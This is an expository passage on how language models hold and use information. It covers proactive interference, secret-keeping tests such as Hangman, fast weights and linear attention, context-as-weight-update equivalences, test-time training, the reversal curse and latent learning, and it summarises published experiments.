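Interference also arises when a value changes. For example, a nurse might record a patient's blood pressure as 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. Someone asked for the latest reading has to give 125 and ignore the two earlier readings. Psychologists call the difficulty of doing this proactive interference.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with 46 categories, such as visual art and landforms. Each category received between 3 and 400 values in turn, with updates to different categories mixed together, and the models had to give the latest value for each. Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. The errors were mostly earlier values from the right category. Accuracy also declined when the researchers kept input length constant, and telling the models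 to disregard the old values helped very little.

Wang and Sun contrast this with people, whose recall gets worse at first, then levels off, apparently because they can detach an outdated value from its category before taking in the new one. The contrast is in the shape of the decline, since nobody could keep 46 current values in working memory.

*Learning to Forget*, a 2026 paper on reducing this interference, gives a plausible reason for the difference: every entry in the cache takes part in every attention step, and standard attention has no separate mechanism for suppressing old ones. The model also computed the entry for 120 before 128 arrived and doesn't revise entries afterwards, so the old entry can't contain any sign that it is out of date. The model has to work that out when it reads the cache. It may be able to do so reliably, because softmax can give an old entry a share of attention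 close to zero if the query distinguishes it from the current one.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) repeated the test on 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and asked for the first value in each category as well as the latest. With 3 values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, where new material disrupts old material more than old disrupts new.

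Models varied widely around these averages. On a score combining all the list lengths, with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 reached 186 for first values but only 22 for latest values. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 178 and 170. Wang and Sun had found that larger models resisted interference from old values better, but Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained only 6% of the variation. Whatever the reason for it, Claude Opus 4.5's result shows that a deployed language model can largely overcome this interference.

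In *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, Qian (2026) found that models with better memory for the context were not necessarily better at forgetting parts of it on request.

### Can a model work on what it holds?

In tests by de Langis and colleagues, models that could repeat 50 digits in order made mistakes when repeating 15 in reverse. Qwen2-7B got none of the 15-digit reversals right.

They also gave the models a card-sorting test, in which the player must work out from feedback whether to sort by number, colour or shape. The rule changes without warning every 10 to 15 cards. Healthy adults get about 77% right. Given the same instructions as people, the six language models got between 12% and 32%, no better than choosing one of the three rules at random for each card. An explicit strategy in the prompt helped, but the best result was only 52%.

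In another test, the models had to respond to the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB. When the surrounding letters called for the opposite response, the models were right 40% to 60% of the time, compared with 93% to 96% for people. De Langis and colleagues conclude that the models had plenty of memory but little control over it. Letting a model reason in writing before answering largely removed the problem on this test. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose from 47% to 91%, although it wrote hundreds of tokens to solve a problem that takes a person half a second. Written reasoning helped much less on the test with cards.

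In one test, models kept running totals much more accurately when they could write out the steps. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models problems such as this one: Leo and Carol have 15 points each, Carol gives Leo 2, Leo loses 2, and then he loses 3. How many does Leo have? (The answer is 12.) When the models had to reply with only a number, within 16 tokens, they got 84.9% of single additions and subtractions right, but only 31.7% of problems with three to seven updates. When they had 512 tokens and were told to think step by step, they got 88.0% of the same multi-update problems right.

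The 31.7% is somewhat misleading, because some models did not follow the instruction and started explaining their working. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran out of tokens on all 60 problems and scored zero, but it solved all 60 when it had enough tokens to finish. GPT-5.2 mostly followed the instruction and got 56 right with its reasoning mode off. From 50 updates on, no model, including GPT-5.2, got more than 2 out of 20.

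A natural explanation is that a reply without written steps has to be computed in a limited number of layers, whereas each written subtotal gives the model another full pass. Still, a transformer doesn't need one layer per update. *How do language models track state*, a 2025 paper, reports that transformers can learn efficient ways to track a changing state, including an associative scan, which combines neighbouring updates into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on, so 64 updates take six rounds instead of 64. The failures in Hou and colleagues' test may therefore reflect what the models learned to do at least as much as what their architecture allows.

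Models manipulate information much less reliably than they store it, and writing out the steps helps a great deal. People also use paper for long sums, and Hou and colleagues don't claim that the models' scores are comparable to human ones. The newest models they tested date from late 2025, and later ones may well manage more without written steps.

### Can a model keep something to itself?

In all of these tests, the models could consult the material in the context, so the results don't resolve Huang and colleagues' objection. To avoid this problem, Huang and colleagues told 17 models to think of a number from one to ten without revealing it. The conversation then included a reply confirming that the model had chosen a number, followed by a question such as "Is it four?" They ran 200 separate conversations for each number.

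If someone really picks a number from one to ten, the fractions of conversations in which they say yes to one, to two, and so on should add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, they added up to less than 0.05. Seven models never said yes in 2,000 conversations, which is inconsistent with having picked any of the ten numbers.

A few models had totals close to 1, but that doesn't show they had chosen a number. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 1.085, mostly by saying yes to seven 60% of the time and to six 20% of the time. Its total was 2.18 when the range was one to three, and 0 when the range was one to thirty.

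This behaviour fits how the cache works. The model computes the cache from the text, and chance enters only when the program picks a token, so a number that never becomes a token can't have been chosen at random. The same text produces the same activations, so the model could still arrive at the same number every time, such as seven, and pass the test perfectly.

In Huang and colleagues' second experiment, a guessing game, GPT-4o had to choose a secret object and answer questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. It contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and answered all 250 without a contradiction in only 13.5% of games. They attribute this to the lack of a stable hidden object. But when they told the model what the object was and gave it the correct rankings of size, weight and other properties, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games, so much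 of the difficulty must have come from something other than remembering an unstated object.

Their third experiment is more convincing. It uses a magician's routine in which someone thinks of four numbers, then duplicates, moves and discards them as instructed. The last number left always matches one set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, models got the match right in at most 26% of trials, and most models in fewer than 6%. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, got it right every time. Huang and colleagues regard written reasoning as a way around the problem, as a calculator lets someone avoid mental arithmetic. That seems fair if the question is what the activations can hold, but writing out reasoning is also part of how such models normally work.

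However, chat systems commonly discard reasoning text between turns, so a word that a model chose privately for a game of Hangman may be gone by the first guess. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had four open reasoning models host the game. After four turns, they split each game into several copies. In one copy they asked the model for the secret word, and in the others they asked whether it was one of five words that fitted the clues so far, including the word revealed in the first copy.

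When the models had only the visible conversation, they confirmed their own word and rejected the rest in just 2% to 12% of games. Four existing memory systems, designed to save and retrieve parts of conversations, reached at most 14%. Baldelli and colleagues also documented the failure in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They offer a proof that the problem is unavoidable. If two secret words both fit the visible conversation, and the model has nothing else to go on, it must respond the same way whichever word is the secret, so it can't give the right answer for both. The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word while the conversation stayed the same, so it doesn't rule out a model that works out the same word from the same opening every time. None of the four models did this reliably.

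Giving the models a private place to write solved most of the problem in Hangman. When Baldelli and colleagues kept the models' reasoning from one turn to the next, the models were consistent in 82% to 98% of games. A short note that the model rewrote after each turn worked about as well, at 76% to 100%, and usually took fewer than 100 tokens. Notes helped less reliably when the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness, where results ranged from 18% to 96%. In both games, the secret was ordinary text in the model's context that the program hid from the other player.

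## Is there a sharp line between weights and working state?

In an ordinary transformer, reading a text adds to the cache but doesn't change the weights, so the two are easy to tell apart. The distinction is harder to draw in models that store what they read in fast weights, a matrix that they then use like a layer's weights. The mathematics behind fast weights also links ordinary attention to ordinary training, so some researchers describe a prompt as an implicit change to a model's weights.

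### Fast weights before transformers

Changing connections and circulating signals can serve some of the same functions. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts suggested in 1943, in a founding paper on neural networks, that loops of activity could simulate the effect of alterable connections. Irie and Gershman, who recount this history, add that later researchers wanted connections that actually changed. Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut (1987) built networks in which each effective weight was the sum of a slow weight and a fast one. A single training algorithm adjusted both, at different rates.

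In 1991 and 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber described systems with two networks, one slow and one fast. Ordinary training set the slow network's weights, teaching it to read the input and generate changes to the fast network's weights.

Generating every weight separately would have been impractical, so the slow network produced two short vectors and multiplied each number in one by each number in the other, an operation called the outer product. If each vector has 128 numbers, the network generates 256 numbers to determine 16,384 weight changes.

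*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that a family of simplified transformers performs the same computation as fast weight programmers, apart from a normalising step.

### How attention turns into a matrix

Standard attention computes y = V softmax(Kᵀq), where K and V hold a key and a value for every token so far and q is the current query. Without the softmax, this becomes

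y = V(Kᵀq)

As written, the model compares the query with every key and then adds up the values. But matrix multiplication gives the same result however one groups the factors, so the model can multiply V by Kᵀ before any query arrives:

y = (VKᵀ)q = Wq

W = VKᵀ = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ

Each term is the outer product of one token's value and key. A new token adds one term, so the model can update W and discard the key and value:

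W ← W + vkᵀ (write)

y = Wq (read)

This method is called linear attention because its total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. W stays the same size however long the text is. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, W has 16,384 numbers, and a cache that stores each token's key and value exceeds that size after 64 tokens.

Irie and Gershman point out that this equivalence means that, without softmax, a cache that grows forever is no more powerful than a matrix of fixed size.

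### What happens when keys overlap?

Suppose a text gives the table numbers of two wedding guests, 5 for Dina and 10 for Omar. Dina's key is (1, 0) and Omar's is (0.6, 0.8). Each value is a single number, so W is one row of two weights, and adding the entries gives

W = 5 × (1, 0) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (11, 8)

A query for Dina returns 11 instead of 5, because the keys overlap and six-tenths of Omar's 10 has leaked into her answer.

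Schlag and colleagues proposed replacing pure addition with the delta rule, an error-correcting method from 1960:

W ← W + (v − Wk)kᵀ

The model first reads what W already returns for the new key, then writes only the difference. After Dina's entry, W is (5, 0). Omar's key gets 3 from it, which is 7 too low, so the model adds 7 × (0.6, 0.8) and arrives at (9.2, 5.6). Omar's answer is now exactly 10, but Dina's is 9.2. (Working models also learn how strongly to apply each correction.)

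A cache stores the two pairs separately. The query for Dina scores 1 against Dina's key and 0.6 against Omar's. If the model multiplies the scores by 10 before the softmax, the shares are about 98% and 2%, and the output is about 5.1.

| Memory | Dina (correct: 5) | Omar (correct: 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix, entries added | 11 | 13 |
| Matrix, delta rule | 9.2 | 10 |
| Cache with sharp softmax | 5.1 | 9.9 |

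A cache without softmax also returns 11 for Dina, so keeping the entries separate isn't enough by itself. Softmax helps because it weighs each score against the others before the model mixes any values. Once the model has added the entries into one matrix, it has no separate scores to weigh.

The matrix in this example is large enough to return both table numbers exactly, with weights of (5, 8.75). Repeatedly applying the delta rule to the two guests approaches those weights, with each round leaving 36% of the previous error. Ordinary training can fit facts with overlapping keys in much the same way, through many repetitions, whereas a model reading a text usually processes each token once. Capacity is still limited. Schlag and colleagues note that storing more associations than there are numbers in a key produces errors, because some keys must then overlap.

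Overwriting helps when a value changes. Suppose the blood pressure readings of 120, 128 and 125 all have the same key, of length 1. Addition returns their sum, 373. The delta rule returns the latest reading, 125. Softmax gives identical keys equal shares, so it returns the average, about 124.3. Keys in a real cache also reflect position and surrounding text, so a query can single out the latest reading, but models often fail to do this when there are many old values. However, a model that relies only on the delta rule can no longer report the first reading, taken on arrival.

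Irie and Gershman report that the delta rule consistently performs better than pure addition across many tasks, and that the original linear transformer performs well below the standard one. Many newer designs also shrink the old matrix a little at each step, so earlier entries fade.

*TideCache* (2026) describes some current hybrid models that place one layer of full attention after every few layers with a fixed-size state. In one of them, Ring-2.6-1T, the cache for 67,000 tokens takes about 21 times as much memory on each processor as one copy of the fixed-size state. At twice the length, the ratio would double.

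### A trained layer as attention over its training data

The derivation also runs backwards. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, applied it to the ordinary weights of a layer. When gradient descent trains a layer, each example changes the weights by an outer product of the layer's input, x, and an error signal, e, that indicates how the output should have differed. After T training inputs, the matrix is

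W = W₀ + e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + e_T x_Tᵀ

where W₀ is the matrix before training. For a new input x, the layer therefore computes

Wx = W₀x + e₁(x₁·x) + e₂(x₂·x) + … + e_T(x_T·x)

Everything after W₀x is attention without softmax. The training inputs act as keys, the error signals as values, and the new input as the query. If the new input is at right angles to every training input, training doesn't change the result.

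A linear layer trained by gradient descent can be written as attention over its training inputs, using mathematics that Irie and colleagues date to the 1960s. One therefore can't distinguish stored knowledge from working state by the form of the equation. This equivalence also complicates the picture of the cache, because the matrices that produce its keys and values are themselves trained layers. Attention in a transformer then involves two lookups, one among training inputs and one among the tokens in the context.

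They also say that in this form "nothing is forgotten", and that retrieval is roughly the only limit on what the network remembers. That is true of the formula but overstates what a real layer keeps. The two forms give the same outputs, but the summed weights contain less information than the list of entries. The weights (11, 8) could have come from Dina and Omar or from countless other pairs of entries, so nobody can recover the original list from them.

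The list would also be much larger than the set of weights. A layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs has 64 million weights, but listing its inputs and error signals for 15 trillion training tokens would take 240 quadrillion numbers. The formula is exact only for plain gradient descent, and developers usually train large models with methods that rescale each weight's change separately.

### Does a prompt change the weights?

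If trained weights amount to attention over examples, then attention over examples in a prompt might amount to training. Suppose a prompt pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, then asks for the partner of 4. A model with a single weight, starting at 0, could learn the rule by gradient descent. With a learning rate of 0.2, one step sets the weight to

0.2 × (3×1 + 6×2) = 3

and the prediction for 4 is 12. Attention without softmax can use the inputs as keys, their partners as values and 4 as the query. With the same factor of 0.2, it returns

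0.2 × (3×(1×4) + 6×(2×4)) = 12

The two calculations involve the same arithmetic in a different order. With the learning rate used here, a single step reaches the answer, though usually one step only gets closer. Irie and Gershman explain that Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2023) worked out weights that make a linear attention layer carry out this kind of gradient descent for regression problems.

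The construction proves that attention *can* run a learning algorithm, but not that language models do so, since it uses hand-chosen weights, omits softmax and handles only a very simple task. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi discuss the question in a 2024 position paper, *Do pretrained transformers learn in-context by gradient descent?* Irie and Gershman offer a less specific explanation of in-context learning. A model trained to predict the next token always sees the correct token right after its prediction, so training gives it practice in learning from feedback. Researchers had trained a recurrent network to learn regression tasks from examples in its input by 2001, long before large language models.

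Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, made a more general claim, which covers softmax attention and any prompt. Let a be the output of attention for the current token without the context, and let a_C be the output with it. The feed-forward part then multiplies a_C by its first matrix, W. The same result follows from a if one changes W by

ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

Multiplying ΔW by a cancels the fraction and leaves W(a_C − a). Adding Wa gives Wa_C, which is what the model computes when the context is present. ΔW has the same outer-product form as a ROME edit. Dherin and colleagues suggest that editing methods act on the mechanism the model uses to adapt to its context.

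In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to current model designs and tested it on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. One prompt was a request for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. With modified weights and no prompt, the models could produce the same forecast as the original models did with the prompt. However, low-precision arithmetic made the simplest version of the method unstable.

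The weight change that Dherin and colleagues describe is weaker evidence against a sharp line than it sounds. They call it "implicit" because the hardware never computes it in normal use. It also differs for each token. Goldwaser and colleagues recalculated it for every token they generated, and each time they first had to run the original model with the full context to find out what the modified one should do. The change doesn't store the text, because it has to be rebuilt from the text at every use. A ROME edit, by contrast, stays in place and works for later questions about its subject.

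As tokens enter the context, the implicit change grows in steps, which Dherin and colleagues write as gradient descent. They acknowledge that any sequence of added changes can be written this way with a suitable choice of loss. Their equivalence also holds for an untrained network with random weights, which wouldn't respond sensibly to a prompt, so the equivalence alone can't explain why trained models learn from examples.

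Their experiments are more informative on that point. The researchers gave a transformer trained on linear regression a series of examples, and separately trained its feed-forward weights on the same examples. The implicit weight changes and the real ones reduced the error at similar rates and pointed in similar directions. This supports the comparison with training, at least for simple regression.

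They also looked for one fixed weight change that could replace a context for any next token. No such change can be exact for general transformers, but in a one-layer transformer, an approximation worked better on new queries as the number of queries used to fit it rose to 100. A fixed change could stay in the weights, and this approach resembles methods for making context permanent.

### Models that train while they read

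Some models change their weights during use. The delta rule is an example, because it is one step of gradient descent on the squared difference between v and Wk. *Double-Take* (2026) describes how, in 2024, Sun and colleagues replaced the matrix W with a small network that the model trains on the text as it arrives, an approach called test-time training.

In *Titans*, Behrouz and Zhong (2025) added a trainable memory module alongside attention. The module compresses earlier input into a summary that attention can use. Google Research's *Titans + MIRAS* explains that what the module writes depends on surprise, meaning a large gap between the new input and what the module currently stores. It also distinguishes this memory from a "persistent" one made of fixed weights. Behrouz and Zhong call the module long-term memory, but it holds what came earlier in the input, so it is long-term only compared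 with the attention window.

In a related method, TTT-E2E, the model keeps training on next-token prediction using its input text, but this changes only the feed-forward weights in the last quarter of its layers. Its developers, writing for NVIDIA, explain that the original training has to make the weights a good starting point for this. *Learning Long Context at Inference* reports that accuracy stayed stable as the context grew, in tests of up to 128,000 tokens. In *Test-Time Training Done Right*, by other researchers, the trainable part reaches 40% of the size of the model's parameters.

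*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also used some of the model's own weights as the trainable part. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) does this with the second feed-forward matrix in the last quarter of the layers, which comes to 453 million weights in Qwen3-8B. ROME edits the same kind of matrix to change a fact, so new material from a document and old knowledge from training are stored in the same weights.

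To measure what such weights retain, the researchers compared how well a model predicts a document under three conditions:

- It sees only a recent window of text, 2,048 tokens long.
- It sees the full document.
- It sees only the window, but its weights have changed as it read the earlier text.

The gap in prediction scores between seeing only the window and seeing the full document shows how much the earlier text helps. The part of that gap that the updated weights close shows how much they retained from that text. The model predicts each chunk before training on it, so it can't score well by having already seen the answer. The researchers also recomputed the window from scratch for each chunk, because cached keys and values could have carried information from text that had already left the window.

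However, a model can get better at predicting text without getting better at retrieving facts from it. After reading 50 pages of a lease, it might predict legal phrasing more accurately but still fail to retrieve the tenant's name. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) therefore measures retrieval separately from average prediction error.

*Beyond Perplexity* (2026) sets a higher standard for claims that a deployed model remembers. Testers should ask about the new information after unrelated turns or tasks. If the claim concerns procedures, they should require the model to act on the information rather than repeat it. They should also compare the results with those from putting the same evidence in the prompt or retrieving it from a database.

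### Does the same formula mean the same memory?

Researchers disagree on how to classify the cache. A survey by Han and colleagues groups it with the weights as parametric memory. *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (2026) excludes an ordinary cache from that category because it is a by-product of reading rather than the result of a separate learning process.

Engineers have a more useful definition, in which a system's state is whatever it carries forward that, together with the next input, determines what it does next. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that the cache meets this definition exactly. The weights also affect what comes next, but in an ordinary model they don't change from token to token. By this standard, a fast-weight matrix is working state even though the model uses it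 like a layer of weights.

The equations leave out how long a memory lasts, how its size changes, whom it affects and what causes a write, all of which matter in practice.

| Carrier | Lasts | Size | Affects | What causes a write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Until the developer changes them | Fixed | Every user | Training |
| Key-value cache | Usually until the context ends | Grows with the text | Contexts that contain the text | Every token |
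| Linear-attention matrix | Usually until the context ends | Fixed | One context | Every token |
| Implicit weight change | One token | Never stored | One prediction | None takes place |
| Weights trained in use | Until someone resets them | Fixed | Depends on the operator | Prediction error |

Working state can take up more memory than the weights, so size alone doesn't distinguish them. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that a cache for a million tokens in Llama 3 70B would take 328 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the weights. The important difference is whether storage grows to hold new entries. A linear-attention matrix has a fixed size, so new entries interfere with old ones, as they do in trained weights, although the matrix is usually as short-lived as a cache.

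A cache can also outlast a conversation. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (2026) describes caches as persistent and shareable, and *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) notes that services may reuse one when a later prompt matches. If a law firm's assistant starts every conversation with the same handbook, the service could compute the handbook's cache once, keep it for months and use it for every employee.

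That makes the cache durable and shared, but it doesn't mean the model has learned the handbook. Reusing the cache saves computation, and the model would give essentially the same answers if it processed the handbook afresh each time. A conversation without the handbook doesn't benefit from the cache. If the firm trained the handbook into the weights instead, it could affect every conversation, including those on other topics.

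The same calculation can turn weights trained in use into either working state or stored knowledge, depending on whether the operator keeps the changes. In Qwen3-8B, the 453 million weights trained this way serve as working state if the software restores their original values when the document ends, but become stored knowledge if it keeps the new values for the next conversation. Weights that are kept might carry details from one person's document into another person's answers, so *Beyond Perplexity* calls for tests of deletion or of separation between users when a system stores personal data.

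## Does it matter whether a model learned something in training or is reading it now?

A model can get new information through training or through its prompt. Researchers have given models the same material in each way, and what the models can do with it often depends on which way they received it.

### The same 50 examples by either route

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, using four small open models: Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. Each model had to learn from 50 examples that used invented words, so it couldn't rely on its earlier training for their meanings. To find the "brindlex" of 42 and 27, for instance, it had to infer from the examples which operation the word stood for.

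The researchers presented the examples in three ways:

- The examples were in the prompt, and the weights stayed fixed.
- The researchers updated all the weights on the examples, then asked the question without them.
- They updated the weights, then also put the examples in the prompt.

The updates used a standard form of gradient descent and took 2 or 20 steps, each using all 50 examples. The model started again from its original weights for every test question.

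When the examples were facts to remember, all four models recalled every fact if the facts were in the prompt. They recalled less than 1% from updated weights alone after 2 training steps, and between 2% and 5% after 20. The smallest Qwen model recalled only 4.7% even after 200 steps.

The results for skills were mixed, although many researchers expect weight updates to suit new skills and context to suit facts. On a task that required adding or subtracting by a demonstrated rule, the smallest Qwen model answered 95% correctly after 2 steps of weight updates and 77% correctly from the prompt. The largest Qwen model answered 8% correctly after the updates and 86% correctly from the prompt.

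One task had two parts. The model had to compare two numbers, then add or subtract them depending on the result. All four models did best with both routes together, as these results after 2 steps show:

| Model | Prompt only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 26% | 41% | 64% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66% | 25% | 76% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54% | 3% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81% | 47% | 94% |

With 20 steps, the three Qwen models reached between 88% and 99% using both.

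Niu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the smallest Qwen model by picking out 120 neurons associated with judging the condition and 120 with the arithmetic. The condition neurons were less active when the model had only updated weights, the arithmetic neurons were less active when it had only the prompt, and both groups were fairly active when it had both. This suggests that training and the prompt support different parts of the task. But they didn't switch any of these neurons off to see whether performance fell, so the neurons may not be what made the difference.

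The paper's conclusion that the task requires both kinds of memory seems too strong, because the Llama model got 81% from the prompt alone. A model that uses both routes also gets the examples twice, once in training and once in the prompt. Without a test that repeats the examples in the prompt, it's hard to know how much of the gain comes from repetition.

The near-zero recall from weights is also due more to this way of updating them than to a limit of weights in general, since ordinary training does store facts in weights after enough repetition.

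### The reversal curse

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of material. It can teach facts far more reliably than those brief updates did, but the model may be able to use each fact in only one direction.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They wrote each fact in 30 ways, but for the facts they later tested, they always kept the name and the description in the same order. The largest version of GPT-3 gave these results:

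| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

A description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name, which partly explains the 50% but not the 0.0%, where the correct answer was a name. The model gave that name no more probability than a random name from the training set.

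GPT-3 could handle the logic, since it reversed every fact correctly when the prompt contained the statement and three worked examples of reversal. Models did not get better at reversing facts learned in training when Berglund and colleagues varied the model size, used a training set more than ten times as large, or added facts stated in both orders, from which a model might have learned that such statements are reversible.

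They found signs of the same problem with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of a celebrity 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs. When given the parent instead, it named the celebrity in only 33% of those pairs. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers selected pairs that GPT-4 could already answer in one direction, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid discussing private individuals. However, the first generation of Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming parents than children.

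A likely explanation is that training rewards only the prediction being made. When a sentence starts with Uriah Hawthorne and ends with his composition, training adjusts the weights so that the name leads to the composition, but nothing in that step rewards a link from the composition back to the name. The store of house numbers had the same limitation, since Ada's key retrieved the number 5 but the number 5 couldn't be used as a key to retrieve Ada.

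A good learner wouldn't reverse every sentence. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" isn't always a valid inverse of "A is B". For example, the fact that Uriah Hawthorne is a composer doesn't mean that any given composer is Uriah Hawthorne. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by using descriptions that fitted only one person.

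Changing how a model is trained can help it answer reversed questions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid parts of each training sentence and had the model fill them in, so that it sometimes had to predict the name from the description. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, accuracy rose from near zero to 45% in a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. It reached 86% in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. When the researchers never hid the part that the reversed question asks for, accuracy was 0%.

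They then compared the activations for a fact with those for its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't find a consistent relationship that linked a fact to its reverse but not to certain other facts. The models seem to have stored a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, although the classifier could have missed a more complex relationship.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, that the name of Alice's husband is Bob. They also trained it on sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which are true whoever Alice's husband is. The model then answered about half of the reversed questions, such as who Bob's wife is, without being trained on the reversed statements.

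This appears to fit Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding, because the extra sentences train the model to give Alice as an answer. The method's accuracy depended on details that shouldn't matter to someone who has understood the fact. It was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only 10% with three-token names.

### Fine-tuning compared with reading

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, extended the comparison to other kinds of inference. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on several sets of facts and, separately, put the same facts in its prompt.

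The model answered reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities almost perfectly when the facts were in the prompt, but almost never correctly after it was fine-tuned on them. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had appeared as answers in training, whatever description the question contained. The model was also much better at syllogisms, which required it to combine two statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", when it read the statements in the prompt than when it learned them through fine-tuning.

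The gap was smaller when the facts supported each other. The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense words so that the model couldn't use what it already knew, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. After fine-tuning on these articles, the model did better than chance on reversed questions. It may have inferred the answers from other facts. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" might fail to reverse that statement, but it could still guess that eagles are birds because they have wings.

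Reading the articles generally worked better than fine-tuning on them. Neither worked well when the only fact the articles gave about a category was the broader group it belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest.

Reading from the prompt has a practical limit too. For the largest sets of documents, the researchers put only an eighth in the prompt, partly because long contexts caused interference.

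Fine-tuning worked much better when a model first read the training material and wrote out rewordings, reversals and other consequences, which were then added to the training data. The results often matched or beat those from having the model read the material in its prompt. The weights could therefore hold the reversed facts, but training on the original statements alone didn't put them there. With this method, someone has to decide before training which consequences are worth writing out.

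### Latent learning

Rats can learn things they have no immediate use for, which psychologists call latent learning. In experiments that began in the 1920s, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters put them back in the maze hungry or thirsty, the rats rushed to the right places.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that neural networks are usually poor at this when they have to rely on their weights, and that the reversal curse is one example. They trained transformers from scratch so they would know exactly what the models had encountered.

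In one test, the models learned 4,096 codebooks, each replacing 40 symbols with other symbols. Training included the full definition of every codebook and many messages encoded with it. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a message.

The models could recite these definitions, including the unused symbols. They could also encode messages containing those symbols when the definition was in the context. When it wasn't, and they had to rely on what they had learned in training, they got almost none of the messages right.

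A test of reversals gave a similar result. The models learned 20,000 statements about 1,000 invented entities, along with the reversals of 19,800 of those statements. They still almost always failed on the other 200 reversals.

The researchers also built an artificial version of the rat experiments. An agent learned to find 15 of the 20 objects in each maze. It passed the other 5 on the way, but they were never its goal. It was much worse at finding those 5 later, although it sometimes came across them by exploring.

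Next, the researchers added oracle retrieval, which always puts at least one relevant training document into the context, usually with some irrelevant ones. The models did very well on the unused symbols and the missing reversals. The agents also improved, though they still found the 5 neglected objects much less often than the others. Practical retrieval systems have to find the right document, a problem the oracle avoids.

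Retrieval also gives the model more text to process during training, which might have caused the improvement. To check, the researchers trained some models without retrieval on much larger batches of text, and trained others with retrieval that supplied only irrelevant documents. Neither group improved noticeably on the difficult questions.

One in eight of the original reversal examples stated a relation and its reverse together, so the models could practise working out one from the other. In another control, the researchers removed these examples. Retrieval still supplied the right documents, but the models answered only about 12% of the missing reversals correctly. Without similar practice on codebooks, the figure was about 6%.

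Putting information in the context therefore isn't enough for a model to use it flexibly. The weights determine what a model can do with the text it reads, and these weights hadn't had the right training. Large language models probably get that training from ordinary text, where writers often introduce a fact and then rely on it a few lines later.

Models can also learn to use the context as a cue for stored facts. Suppose a prompt pairs Marie Curie with Warsaw and Albert Einstein with Ulm, then gives the name Charles Darwin. The model should answer with his birthplace, Shrewsbury, even though the prompt never mentions birthplaces. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that a model trained to retrieve facts from explicit wording could learn to infer from such examples which kind of fact to retrieve. After fine-tuning on some subjects, it could do this for others.

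### When models do connect separate facts

Models can sometimes draw conclusions from facts spread across different training documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between places with names such as "City 50337" and real cities more than 2,000 kilometres away, such as Sydney. No document gave City 50337's location, but the fine-tuned model could often identify it as Paris and answer questions about its country and food without writing out any reasoning.

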